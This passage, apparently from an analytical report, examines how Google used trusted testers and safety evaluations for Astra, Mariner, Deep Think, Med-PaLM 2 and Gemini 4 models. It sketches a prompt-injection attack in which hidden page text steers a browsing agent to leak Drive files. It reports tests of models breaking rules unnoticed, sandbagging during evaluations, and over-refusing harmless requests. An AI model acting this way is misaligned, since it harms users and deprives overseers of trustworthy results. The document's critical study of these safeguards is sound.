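That early version stored only 45 seconds of video, according to Axios' *Hands on with Project Astra, Google's see-all assistant* (2024). By December Google had extended this to ten minutes. If Astra sampled video at the rate Willison worked out for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 45 seconds would take up about 11,600 tokens and ten minutes about 155,000. (Astra may well compress its video differently.)

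Ten minutes of video memory is still too short to help someone find glasses they took off hours earlier, though the December version could also recall more of its past conversations with the user. A longer video memory would be more useful, but it would also hold more footage of other people in the room.

### Demonstrations on Google's terms

Reporters first tried Astra at the May conference, under close supervision. Engadget used a large touchscreen connected to a downward-facing camera, and concluded that anything like Astra was a long way from reaching people's phones. TechRadar's *Hands-on with Google's Project Astra* describes its reporter's three turns. Beforehand, he had asked how Google might react to a search warrant for Astra's location data, and a company representative asked him not to be adversarial. That request is understandable at a trade show, but testers find out whether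 safeguards work through adversarial use.

Google gave private demonstrations of Astra in California and London in December. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s new Project Astra could be generative AI’s killer app* describes a room with stage sets of a drinks bar and an art gallery. Praveen Srinivasan, one of the project's leaders, said the team had hired a cocktail expert, recorded the conversations and used them to train its first model, so a bar was one of the easiest places to test Astra. Axios saw similar tasks in California, where Astra suggested wines for a beef dinner and identified famous works of art.

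Astra made mistakes even there. It twice greeted Bibo Xu, its product manager, in Mandarin when she wanted English. When Xu showed it a chicken curry recipe and asked which spices were in it, it left out turmeric and curry leaves. It added them after she told it to look again. MIT Technology Review found these mistakes easy to correct, because the user only had to interrupt and repeat the instruction.

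But Astra also began to apologise when it was right. It had correctly identified the paintings in the gallery as replicas, but when the reporter asked why, it treated the question as a complaint. Its apologies were therefore not a reliable sign that it had made a mistake.

Axios's reporter asked Astra for a wine to go with a 1970s mathematics textbook, and it recommended the sparkling rosé. Axios also reported that Astra had no access to a user's email or photos, struggled to tell voices apart in a noisy place, and could not set a timer, which the ordinary Google Assistant had done for years.

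These trials provide decent evidence that Astra could hold a conversation about what it saw, but almost none about its safeguards. Each reporter had a few minutes with it, on Google's premises or at Google's event, and none describes trying to make it reveal something private.

### Phones, glasses and Gemini Live

Between May and December 2024, trusted testers began using Astra on Android phones. Google did not disclose when they started or how many there were, but Fast Company Middle East called them a "small pool" of hand-selected people. In December Google opened a waitlist for volunteers, and Android Central's *Google's Project Astra waitlist signups begin with enhanced AR features* noted that the sign-up page also advertised prototype glasses.

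Hassabis (2024), in *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, wrote that the phone testers had helped Google understand how such an assistant could work in practice, "including implications for safety and ethics", but did not say what those implications were. He also wrote that Astra could now switch between languages, cope better with accents, use Google's Search, Lens and Maps, and reply about as quickly as a person. Some of these improvements may have come from testers' complaints, but Hassabis presented them as features of the version built with Gemini 2.0, and a better model would have brought several of them anyway.

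He also announced that a small group would soon try Astra on prototype glasses. Xu called glasses "one of the most powerful and intuitive form factors" for this kind of AI, according to BGR's *Google Is Hinting That Its AI-Powered Smart Glasses Are Coming Soon*, which cited The Verge. Google had already let selected employees and trusted testers use prototype glasses in public in 2022 for translation, transcription and navigation, according to its *Limited AR Prototype Testing in Public*. Google has said even less about the Astra glasses trial than about the phone trial, and has not disclosed the group's size or any findings.

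Most people encountered Astra's technology through Gemini Live, the part of Google's Gemini app that lets users talk to the model aloud. Pichai (2025), in *Google I/O 2025*, announced on 20 May that Gemini Live now included Astra's camera and screen sharing. All Android users already had the feature, and iPhone users began to get it that day, free of charge. Pichai said people were using it to prepare for job interviews and train for marathons.

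Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant* reported in May 2025 that testers were giving feedback on newer features, namely a more natural voice, better memory and the ability to control a computer. Google now used Astra as an ongoing testbed and planned to add these features to Gemini Live, Search, its developer tools and glasses as they became ready.

In April 2026, almost two years after the first demonstration, Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* still described a research prototype used by "a limited number of trusted testers". The prototype spoke 24 languages, could ignore background conversation and could use Gmail and Calendar. By its own account, Google had dealt with two of the limits Axios found. But the lack of access to email had also given users some protection, because the assistant could not leak the contents of their inboxes.

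### Testers who cannot see the mistake

Xu noticed the missing turmeric because she could read the recipe herself. A blind cook would have had no reason to ask Astra to look again. If Astra similarly failed to mention a flight of stairs or a busy road, someone could be injured.

This difficulty affects one of Astra's most valuable uses, visual interpreting for blind and low-vision people. Google developed a version for them with Aira, a company whose human interpreters describe what a customer's camera shows. Troy Otillio, Aira's chief executive, traced the partnership to a meeting between Sarah Conrad, who had worked in Aira's marketing department, and Gregory Wayne, one of Astra's leaders. In the National Federation of the Blind's *Google and Aira announce an AI visual interpretation pilot*, he said Wayne saw the potential for a model made specifically for visual interpreting.

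In *Google and Aira Launch AI Visual Interpreter Pilot Project*, Danielsen (2025) told members of the federation that the companies had announced their pilot at Google's May 2025 conference. Google and Aira put Astra inside Aira's existing app. The prototype describes a scene as the camera moves, and uses Maps, Photos and Lens to identify objects and places. Google DeepMind introduces one user, Dorsey Parker, a musician who has 8% vision and is losing what remains. He uses Astra on his phone to explore places he doesn't know.

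A professional interpreter supervises these sessions live. Aira's *Meet Project Astra* gives safety as the reason. Of all the safeguards Google has described for Astra, this one fits the risk best, because the interpreter can see errors that the user can't. It is also expensive, since every conversation needs a paid interpreter, and it would be hard to sustain with millions of users.

The trial also supplied training data. Aira's *Project Astra Trusted Tester Terms of Service* states that the company will share selected call recordings with an AI partner. Double Tap's *AI with a Human Touch* describes a related scheme, Build AI, in which users can opt in to contribute anonymised calls, which Aira reviews.

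Google DeepMind credits Aira's users and interpreters with helping to tailor the prototype for blind people. This is more specific than anything it has said about the ordinary Astra testers, though it gives no example of a change. It has not reported how often an interpreter had to step in. That would be the trial's most useful result, because it would show roughly how often an unsupervised Astra would have misled someone who could not check its answers.

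Semafor reported in May 2026 that Aira, which had worked with Google DeepMind, now had AI that could do some of its interpreters' work. Customers could use it hands-free through smart glasses made by Meta, one of Google's rivals. But Otillio said the company had no plans to replace the few hundred interpreters it employs. He said some tasks were still too hard for the AI, such as working out how many stairs are left in a staircase.

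### How Mariner uses a web page

Mariner carried out tasks on ordinary websites in roughly the way a person would, whereas Astra mostly described things. Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* divides the work into observing, planning and acting. Mariner identified the text, images, code and forms in the browser, worked out the steps towards the user's goal, and then clicked, scrolled and typed. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) says that it took frequent screenshots to find the buttons and text it needed.

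In one of Google DeepMind's examples, Mariner finds a family recipe in the user's Google Drive, notes which ingredients are missing from the kitchen, and adds them to a cart on the grocery site Instacart. In doing so, it reads private files, visits a third-party website and gets within a click or two of spending money.

The first testers ran Mariner through an experimental Chrome extension. It could act only in the active tab. Hassabis admitted that it was slow and not always accurate.

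In May 2025 Google enabled Project Mariner to do up to ten tasks at once in browsers on virtual machines, which are simulated computers separate from the user's own. Users could also teach Mariner a task by recording themselves doing it. They could still give it new instructions, stop it or take over, and Google's *How to use Project Mariner* mentions a live view of each task.

The upgrade weakened a safeguard, though. An agent confined to the active tab works in front of its user, who will probably notice if it goes to the wrong site, but nobody can properly watch ten browsers at once. Google has not said whether its testers had tried the upgrade, or whether any of them thought the live view was an adequate substitute.

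### What 83.5% meant

Google's main evidence that Mariner worked was its score on WebVoyager, a test in which an agent carries out whole tasks on real websites. Hassabis reported that Mariner scored 83.5% as a single agent, the best result at the time. The test covers 15 popular sites, according to *Project Mariner*, gentic.news' entry in a catalogue of AI agents.

An agent that scores 83.5% fails about one task in six, which matters more when it takes on several at once. If each of ten tasks independently had an 83.5% chance of success, the chance that all ten would succeed would be about 16% (0.835^10). The version that ran ten tasks was newer and may have been more reliable, so this is only a rough guide to what its users experienced.

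Other agents have since done much better. According to gentic.news, Surfer 2, from the company H, scores 97.1%, which would raise the chance of ten successes in a row to about 75%.

WebVoyager measures competence, and a high score on it is weak evidence of safety. The score counts failing to find a flight the same as booking the wrong one, although the first wastes a few minutes and the second does real damage. The benchmark also uses popular, reputable websites, where an agent is least likely to meet a page written to trick it.

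### From testers to subscribers to closure

Only trusted testers could use Project Mariner for just over five months, from 11 December 2024 to 20 May 2025. Google then opened it to US subscribers of Google AI Ultra, its top paid consumer plan, while still calling it a research prototype.

Google was also making Mariner's capabilities available to developers, with companies as the trusted testers. Pichai said Automation Anywhere and UiPath, which both sell software that automates office work, were already building with the technology ahead of a broader release that summer. Such firms are well placed to notice when an agent fails on a tedious form, but they were also future customers preparing their own products.

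Google wrote in May 2025 that it had worked closely with its testers "to gather feedback and improve" Mariner, but it did not name any fault they had found. Google was similarly vague about auto browse, a feature released in January 2026 that lets Gemini open websites and click around in Chrome. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) quotes Charmaine D'Silva, a director of product, who said testers had used it to schedule appointments and fill out tedious forms. These examples are useful for product design but don't show how often the appointments were wrong.

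On 1 May 2026, Google still listed Mariner among the benefits of its Ultra plan, next to auto browse. It shut Mariner down three days later. In its notice, Google said that the technology had "voyaged to other Google products" and pointed users to Gemini Agent, according to APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026). The article reposted a PCMag report that the closure came without warning, but Google had moved staff off the project in March, Android Authority reported, citing Wired.

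Android Authority attributes the closure mostly to commercial reasons. Agents that work from screenshots need a lot of computing power and can be slow, and customers had started using tools such as OpenClaw and Claude Code, which can also edit files and write software. The site does not mention a safety problem.

In December 2024 Dawn Bloxwich, Google DeepMind's director of responsible development, told MIT Technology Review that the company could pull a product back quickly if something went wrong. The end of Mariner suggests that Google can switch an agent off at short notice. That would stop further harm, but it would not undo harm already done, such as a payment sent or a private email seen by a stranger.

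### People who never agreed to be filmed

When a user points Astra at a café, the camera also captures the other customers. Maria Liakata, who works on language models at Queen Mary University of London, told MIT Technology Review that people could be monitored without their consent. She also found something "unnerving" about a phone becoming a person's eyes.

Glasses make this worse because they are less noticeable than a raised phone. Google said the prototypes in its 2022 trial looked like normal glasses, which suits the wearer but makes it harder for other people to know whether a camera is on. Google introduced an earlier wearable camera and display, Google Glass, in 2013 and announced two years later that it would shut the project down. NYU Stern's *Don’t View Google’s Project Astra Through Rose Colored Glasses* says that many people considered Glass an invasion of privacy and that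 few wanted to buy one.

The privacy controls that Hassabis described for Astra in December 2024 let users delete their sessions easily. He did not mention bystanders, who don't know that a session exists and can't delete it. They have to rely on the user's good manners and on Google's rules for keeping recordings.

Tester feedback is unlikely to fill this gap. Trusted testers can report that Astra misheard them or drained the battery, but the woman at the next table is not in the program and has nobody to complain to. Google could have learned what she thought only by asking, for instance by having testers explain the device to people nearby and record their reactions. If it did this for Astra, it has not published the results.

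### Secrets the user shows by accident

Users can also expose their own private information. MIT Technology Review describes a Google video in which Astra reads an email on a phone's screen to find a door code, and later reminds the user of it. This is a good use of Astra's memory, but because Astra responds to spoken questions, the next person to pick up the phone might ask for the code to the user's building.

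Hassabis wrote that Google was "exploring potential mitigations" against users unintentionally sharing sensitive information with Astra. Testers were therefore using the prototype in December 2024 before Google had settled on a protection. They could delete data in the meantime, but that helps only those who realise afterwards that the camera captured something sensitive, such as a bank statement.

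Bodhisattwa Majumder, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wanted users to have more control than that, including the ability to see what a system has learned about them, correct its mistakes and remove anything they want to keep private. Google DeepMind now describes Astra as able to explain the thinking behind its personalised answers, which meets part of this demand, although explaining one answer doesn't show users everything the system has stored.

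Mariner had a similar problem, because a user could create a link that let anyone who had it replay a task. A replay of the grocery errand might show a friend how to do it, but it might also show whatever else was in the Drive folder when Mariner looked for the recipe. The user had to turn on sharing for that task, which is a sensible precaution, but would still need to check the recording first.

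### Instructions hidden in a web page

Mowshowitz had already judged Gemini 1.5 Pro highly vulnerable to prompt injection. A successful attack on a chatbot usually produces a misleading answer, but an agent such as Mariner could carry out the attacker's instructions.

A dishonest seller on a shopping site could add a line to a product description telling any AI agent to open the user's Drive and paste a document into the review form. If the line were in white letters on a white background, a person would not see it. Mariner read a page's text and code as well as its appearance, so the line could reach the model along with the user's request for coriander. The model would then have to distinguish the user's request from the seller's instruction.

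Hassabis wrote that Google was working to train the model to put the user's instructions ahead of any from outside, so that it could recognise malicious ones in emails, documents or websites. In the next sentence he wrote that this "prevents" users from being exposed to fraud and phishing. That wording implies the protection already worked, although he had just described it as unfinished, and he gave no success rate that would show whether it did.

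A model that resists 99 out of 100 hidden instructions would still protect an inbox poorly, because attackers can try many wordings on many pages and need only one to work. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists no public specification for Mariner that outsiders could use to check its behaviour.

The restriction to the active tab was a useful second defence in the early version. It did not stop the model from following the seller's instructions, but a user who was watching could have seen it leave the shop for Drive and stopped it. Ordinary testers ordering groceries might never come across a malicious page, so specialists would have to plant such instructions to test for this attack. Hassabis wrote that Google worked with outside experts on its prototypes, but he did not say that any of them had done this.

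### Asking before buying

Google said Mariner asked the user for final confirmation before "certain sensitive actions, like purchasing something", to prevent unwanted purchases. In the grocery example, it could fill the cart, but the user had to approve the order.

Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions is the strongest of Mariner's safeguards because it works even when the agent has misinterpreted the task. If Mariner misread a recipe and chose too many onions, or added a gift card because of instructions on a web page, the user would have a chance to refuse. Ordinary software that blocks every payment until the user clicks a button is hard for an attacker to bypass. The safeguard is weaker if the model itself judges which actions are sensitive, because an attacker who has already manipulated its shopping choices might also get it to skip the confirmation. Google did not specify which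 method Mariner used.

Google also did not publish a full list of sensitive actions. In another of its examples, Mariner finds a recent furniture order in the user's email and then looks on Taskrabbit for someone to assemble it. Hiring that person is plainly a purchase, but sending them the user's home address may not be, and the user can't take the address back afterwards.

The confirmation also has to show the right details. A request to approve a hotel for $180 does not help much if the mistake is in the dates. A user with ten errands running might get several requests within a few minutes and would have to read each one as carefully as if they had filled in the form themselves.

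## Gemini Deep Think and the extra time for safety evaluations

In May 2025, Google held back Deep Think, a slower and more powerful mode of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, for safety checks, as it had done with Gemini Ultra about a year and a half earlier. In *Gemini 2.5*, the post that announced the mode, the company said it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" and to consult safety experts. Trusted testers would try Deep Think first. Google released it to subscribers on 1 August, along with a 20-page account of its abilities and risks.

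### Several attempts at one problem

A reasoning model usually works through a problem in a single chain of steps, so an early mistake can spoil the answer. Google DeepMind (2025) explained in July that Deep Think explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before it answers. On a geometry problem, for example, it might try one solution with coordinates and another with symmetry, then use a step from each in the final answer.

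If a single attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5), though the model must still recognise which one is right. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The extra computation also takes time. 9to5Google (2025) reported that a later version usually needed a few minutes to answer, and that only subscribers to Google's $250-a-month plan could use it.

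The method worked well on hard mathematics. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that Deep Think scored 60.7% on the problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which is enough for a bronze medal. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%. But the same method could also help someone work out why a dangerous laboratory procedure had failed, or find a way into a computer network. Google could not assume that its safety results for Pro applied to Deep Think, so it ran the full set of tests again.

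### About ten weeks of early access

Google planned to give trusted testers access to Deep Think through the Gemini API, which lets developers call a model from their own software. It wanted their feedback before a wide release, but did not say how many testers there were or how it chose them.

In July, Google added mathematicians to its trusted testers. An advanced version of Deep Think had just reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and on 21 July Google DeepMind promised to give trusted testers a version of that model before releasing it to subscribers. Subscribers got Deep Think eleven days later, but their version reached only the bronze standard. The mathematicians therefore probably tested a stronger model than the one Google sold.

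The testers were well suited to judging the mathematics, because a long proof can look convincing and still contain a fatal gap that most subscribers would never notice. But they were no better qualified than anyone else to spot a dangerous answer about viruses.

It is also unclear how closely the model that testers got in the spring resembled the August version. In July Google described extra training on theorem proving and on a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, and in August it listed the same training for the subscribers' version. If Google added this training after May, the first testers tried a less capable model.

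### Two early warnings

Google sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level in its Frontier Safety Framework to give itself time to react before a model reaches that level. Deep Think crossed two of these thresholds.

| Critical capability level | What a model at this level could do | Google's finding in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, uplift 1 | Substantially increase the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties | Undecided, but past the alert threshold |
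| Hacking, autonomy 1 | Drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations | Not reached |
| Hacking, uplift 1 | Cut the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less | Not reached, but past the alert threshold |
| AI research, autonomy 1 | Fully automate AI research at a competitive cost | Not reached |
| AI research, uplift 1 | Speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | Not reached |
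| Deceptive alignment, level 1 | Undermine human control if developers add no safeguards | Not reached |
| Deceptive alignment, level 2 | Undermine human control even while people monitor its output | Not reached |

The most important finding concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Deep Think beat earlier Gemini models on multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry, and its longer answers were often more detailed. Google then had eight of its own experts and seven outside experts work through attacks from the point of view of someone with few resources. It asked them how much the model would improve an attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They thought it helped substantially more than searching the web with some parts of an attack, but they disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model.

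Google cited this exercise and the model's general abilities as the main reasons for raising the alert. It ran the capability tests without the safeguards it later added. This improved on the outside testing of Ultra, most of which Google wanted done with the filters on.

Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy hacking exercises, all 13 medium ones and 3 of the 13 hardest, with at least ten attempts at each. The hardest exercises are closest to real attacks, so Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already crossed the alert threshold for hacking.

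Google tested Deep Think's AI research ability on five tasks that take a human engineer several hours. Its average score was 0.96, where 1 is a carefully written human solution, but people given enough time score higher. For speeding up AI research, Google wrote "CCL not reached" in its table of results but "Likely no" in the discussion, which is slightly less certain.

The deception tests measured whether Deep Think could break rules without being caught. In one, it played a customer-support agent that could close more tickets by ignoring company policy, as long as an overseer did not notice. Deep Think passed one of the four stealth challenges that Google counted and three of the eleven challenges on understanding and exploiting its own situation.

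### Releasing a model with the question still open

Google released Deep Think to subscribers before deciding whether the model had reached the critical level for weapons. As a precaution, it treated the model as though it might have reached that level, wrote a safety case and had its Responsibility and Safety Council review the case before launch. Further study might have changed the model's entry in the table without changing what Google had to do.

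The decision does depend on the safeguards, however. Google trained the model and built surrounding systems to withhold dangerous help, and it limited how much each person could use the model. An automated system also reviewed conversations afterwards and passed suspicious ones to human reviewers, including weapons specialists, who could have an account closed. Other specialists tried to bypass these safeguards, and Google used their findings to strengthen them. Google published no figure for how often these attempts succeeded.

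Google argued that building such a weapon takes a long time and many exchanges, which gives the company many chances to notice. This is a good argument about an amateur who needs help at every stage, but it is weaker for a trained chemist who is stuck on one step. The chemist may need only one good reply, and Google cannot take that reply back by reviewing the conversation afterwards.

Deep Think also had a drawback for ordinary users because it sometimes refused harmless requests. It broke Google's content rules less often than Pro in automated text tests, but these refusals made it almost ten percentage points worse at following instructions while remaining safe. Users of Gemini 1.5 Pro had complained about similar refusals a year earlier.

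### Outside groups that were still testing

In addition to the seven experts, a few independent groups tested Deep Think. Google compared this arrangement to an external audit. The groups had not finished testing when Google released the model.

Their interim results on weapons were mixed. The model sometimes gave specific help that a person could act on, but it also made mistakes that only an expert would recognise. They found it about as capable at hacking as earlier models. Their work on deceptive alignment was "still ongoing", and Google relied on its own tests for that area. Later findings could still lead to new safeguards, which Google says it can deploy quickly, but could not affect the first release.

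So either the extra time was too short for the outside testers, or Google chose not to wait for them. Google did not name the groups or say how long they had access to the model. It ran its own evaluations on a preliminary version with a slightly different prompt and setup from the one subscribers received, and it considered the difference unimportant.

Google was a little more open about Gemini 3. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who had tested its models, including Gemini 3. Google (2026) says the UK AI Security Institute also had early access to Gemini 3.

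Deep Think is still better evidence than Bard or Ultra that safety work shaped a release. Specialists found that the model could help with weapons, and Google added safeguards in response before giving subscribers access. The trusted testers' contribution is unknown because Google's account of the risks does not mention their feedback. The account also does not show that the safety work determined the release date. Google was also improving the model's mathematical ability that summer, and might not have been ready to sell it much sooner.

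### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing card

Google had taken much less care to explain itself with the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing the model card. Kahn and Nolan, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

Critics accused Google of breaking its promises. According to Fortune, Google had told the Biden administration in 2023 that it would publish such reports, and it made similar pledges in 2024 under a G7 code of conduct. It had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, which include a pledge of public transparency. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper for an open letter, argues that the release of 2.5 Pro violated the Seoul pledge.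 The letter's signatories included parliamentarians from Britain, which had co-hosted the summit.

A model's risk to the public depends on what it can do and how many people can use it. Google replied that the release of 2.5 Pro was "experimental", but that describes how finished the product was, and the model was open to the public. If the label were enough to postpone a safety report, a company could postpone any report by using it. Google's better defence is that a pledge to be transparent leaves room for argument about timing. A three-week delay is also quite different from never publishing.

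Three weeks can matter, however, because Google later identified 2.5 Pro as the first of its models to cross the alert threshold for hacking. The versions it compared with Deep Think on one of the hacking tests dated from May and June, so the March release may have been weaker, but outsiders could not check at the time. Fortune noted that Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British government's safety institute but had not said whether it did the same with 2.5 Pro.

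Oddly, Google published a detailed card on the day it released Deep Think, a mode that only its highest-paying subscribers could use, but had published none when it released the underlying model to many more people. Perhaps the criticism in the spring had some effect. Google may also have thought that a model past the alert threshold for weapons needed a fuller explanation.

### A shorter wait for Gemini 3

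Google repeated the arrangement in November 2025. It immediately released Gemini 3 Pro in its products as a preview, but Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu announced that Gemini 3 Deep Think would go to safety testers before subscribers. According to 9to5Google, Google again said it needed extra time for safety evaluations, and this time it also mentioned "input from safety testers". Subscribers got the mode on 4 December, less than three weeks later.

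The new wording is better because a safety tester's job is clear. But the wait was far shorter than in the summer, even though the new system was more capable. The new Deep Think scored 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, up from 34.8% for the old one. Google may have moved faster because it had more experience and had already built safeguards for a model that had set off the weapons alert, but it might equally have done less testing.

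Google DeepMind published its frontier safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that November. By then, harmful manipulation had replaced deceptive alignment as one of the framework's four main areas. Google described as exploratory its approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A report on Pro provides useful background for Deep Think but cannot replace tests of Deep Think. Google had made that point in August, when it justified a full evaluation by citing the "exceptional differences" between Deep Think and earlier versions of 2.5 Pro.

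When Google updated Deep Think in 2026, it gave subscribers the new version immediately. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* explains that selected researchers, engineers and companies could apply to use it through the API. Google said this was the first time Deep Think had been available through the API, so the testers of May 2025 had presumably used a private arrangement. Google cited early users, such as the mathematician Lisa Carbone, to show what the model was good for.

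### Argon goes to defenders first

Google gave no safety explanation the next time a large model was delayed. Pichai said in May 2026 that the company's next major release would come in June, and most people expected it to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, but that model never appeared. In *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, Mills (2026) attributed the delay partly to poor morale at Google DeepMind.

Google initially restricted Gemini 4 Argon to cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, who got it thirteen days before the public. Google launched the program on 2 September with more than 650 partners, according to ThreatCluster's *Google Launches Fairwind Program with Advanced Cyber AI Models* (2026). Mills described those who got Argon early as a small group, so most partners probably did not yet have access.

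The US government was another possible tester. Google told Mills it was taking part in a voluntary federal process for examining models before release. Otto, the editor-in-chief of the security news site CyberScoop, reported that an executive order had set up such a process, in which developers submit advanced models up to 30 days before their public release. A government reviewer has an advantage over a trusted tester because its access does not depend on being a good customer. But Google could presumably have released Argon whatever the reviewers thought, since the process is voluntary.

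The restriction fits better with a last round of checks and a head start for defenders than with an effort to fix a weak model. Bloomberg reported on the day of the announcement that some employees had found Argon's performance disappointing, which Google denied. If the employees were right, Google may have wanted time to improve the model, but thirteen days is not long to do that.

Several companies had also tried Argon early. Box, which stores documents for businesses, measured a 14% improvement in accuracy over Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a legal company found a relevant detail that its own expert had missed. Google DeepMind quotes a dozen such customers on its Gemini page, and all of them discuss how well the model works. Google chose the quotations to sell Argon, so some testers may have examined its safety without the page mentioning it.

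### What Google published about Argon

Google posted *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) on 13 October, two hours after the announcement of the wide release. Its much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also dates from October. This was far better than how Google handled Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, the defenders, who had Argon without its usual guardrails, started using it before the public could read its full safety case.

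The report is more than 90 pages long. It assesses weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and in some areas measures Argon against the framework's newer "tracked" levels as well as the critical ones. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although Argon was automating parts of it.

The weapons chapter includes a section on whether Argon recognised that it was being evaluated and deliberately did badly. If a model can do this, every other result is harder to trust, because a low score on a question about nerve agents might reflect either inability or deliberate underperformance. Adding testers would not solve the problem if the model could recognise all of them.

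The chapters on weapons, hacking and manipulation each have a section on outside testing, but these sections are only about a page long, while Google's own assessment of manipulation takes up eleven pages. Outsiders may have done more work than this suggests. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a method that could make outside testing more credible. Google piloted it on Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model for which the stakes are much lower than for Argon.

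The safeguards have also changed since Deep Think. Google DeepMind now monitors Argon's written reasoning and actions, and stops it when necessary. For an agent that can send email or run programs, this is more useful than reading the conversation the next day.

### Carbon and the value of a head start

On 28 October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and again gave it only to selected cybersecurity experts. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a prominent index of AI ability. *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Tops Benchmarks, But You Can't Use It* (Park, 2026) cites a less enthusiastic assessment in Ars Technica, which described Carbon as a slightly improved Argon.

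An upgrade that is modest for most users can be more significant for an attacker. On ExploitGym, a hacking test, Carbon scored 54.8% and Argon 42.0%, according to Google DeepMind, though the gap on two other security tests was five points or less. Giving defenders access first is a sensible response to that kind of improvement. It doesn't help with biological weapons, because there is no equivalent of a software patch for them, so Google has to rely on testing and safeguards there.

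The value of the head start depends on how fast defenders can work, and with Argon they had thirteen days. A large telecom company might have found and fixed a serious flaw in that time, but a hospital that needs a month to test and install a patch would still have been exposed when everyone else got the model.

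## Research institutions and robot makers as trusted testers

Google has also given unreleased systems to hospitals, universities and robot makers. These testers have things Google lacks, such as patients, microbiology laboratories or a robot that works in a brewery. Their staff can often tell when a plausible answer is wrong, just as the mathematicians who tried the Olympiad version of Deep Think could check a proof. Many of these testers also buy from Google, sell products built on its models or do research with it, so they have their own reasons to want the test to go well.

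### A medical model and hospital records

Med-PaLM 2 was a language model that Google adapted to answer medical questions and summarise medical documents. Its predecessor was the first AI system to score above 60% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, according to Google Research. *A responsible path to generative AI in healthcare* (Gupta and Waldron, 13 April 2023) reported that Med-PaLM 2 had exceeded 85%, which it called expert level. The model also scored 72.3% on questions from Indian medical exams.

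Medical exam questions include the facts a candidate needs and have one right answer, but a real patient's file might contain two conflicting lists of medicines and nothing about the fall that brought the patient to hospital. Before the trial, Google had asked clinicians and laypeople to rate the model's answers on criteria including bias, reasoning and possible harm. Gupta and Waldron acknowledged that the company still had to learn how to turn good exam results into something useful for health workers and patients.

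Google therefore planned to give the model to selected Google Cloud customers within weeks. It wanted them to explore possible uses, share feedback and help it find safe ways to use the technology. Gupta and Waldron described the group as "a handful of trusted healthcare organizations" and did not name any. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, had been testing the model since that April, Deccan Herald reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. Google and the clinic had already worked together on an algorithm for treating head and neck cancer.

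The testers kept control of their data, which they encrypted so that Google could not read it, according to The Decoder, which also relied on the Journal. This protected patients' privacy but made the test less informative. When a Google employee corrected one of Bard's answers, the company received both the mistake and the correction. By contrast, Google would learn of a mistake by Med-PaLM 2 only if a hospital noticed it, decided it was worth reporting, and described it without identifying the patient.

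Greg Corrado, a senior research director who worked on the model, was blunter than the announcement about why caution was needed. DailyAI's *Google begins testing its Med-PaLM 2 medical question answering model* quotes him as saying he did not yet want such technology "in my family's healthcare journey". He also thought it could expand tenfold the areas of healthcare where AI is useful. Together, these opinions make a good case for letting a few hospitals try the model before many others could.

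The trial was also a step towards a sale. In the same announcement, Gupta and Waldron introduced software that speeds up insurance claims, and told readers interested in Google Cloud's other generative AI to join its Trusted Tester program or call their sales representative. A hospital choosing a supplier may well be a demanding tester, since it will have to use the product it chooses, but its complaints go to the supplier and other hospitals may never hear them.

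Med-PaLM 2 later became one of the models behind MedLM, a family of healthcare models that Google offered to its cloud customers. By 2026, the medical model on Google's list of tools that researchers use every day was MedGemma.

### Scientists who can check a hypothesis

On 19 February 2025 Google introduced the AI co-scientist, a research system built on Gemini 2.0. A scientist describes a goal, such as understanding how a microbe spreads, in ordinary language. The system suggests testable hypotheses, with a summary of the relevant literature and a possible method, according to Google's *We're launching a new AI system for scientists* (2025).

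Several AI agents divide the work, which TechRadar lists as Generation, Reflection, Ranking, Evolution, Proximity and Meta-review. Roughly, and in that order, they propose ideas, criticise them, compare them to find the best, improve the leading ones, group similar ones and draw general lessons from the criticism. Scientists can add their own ideas or object to the system's.

R&D World reported that research organisations applied for early access through an online form and could use the system through a website or connect it to their own software. CIO Insider put the first group at about 20 leading researchers, but that number is unconfirmed.

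Google admitted that the co-scientist needed better literature searches and fact-checking, as well as testing by more experts on a wider range of research goals. According to The Decoder, the tester program was meant to provide this broader feedback. Google therefore limited access more to find out whether the system's ideas were good than to prevent harm. A public release would have been a poor way to find out, because most people cannot judge or test a hypothesis about bacterial genetics.

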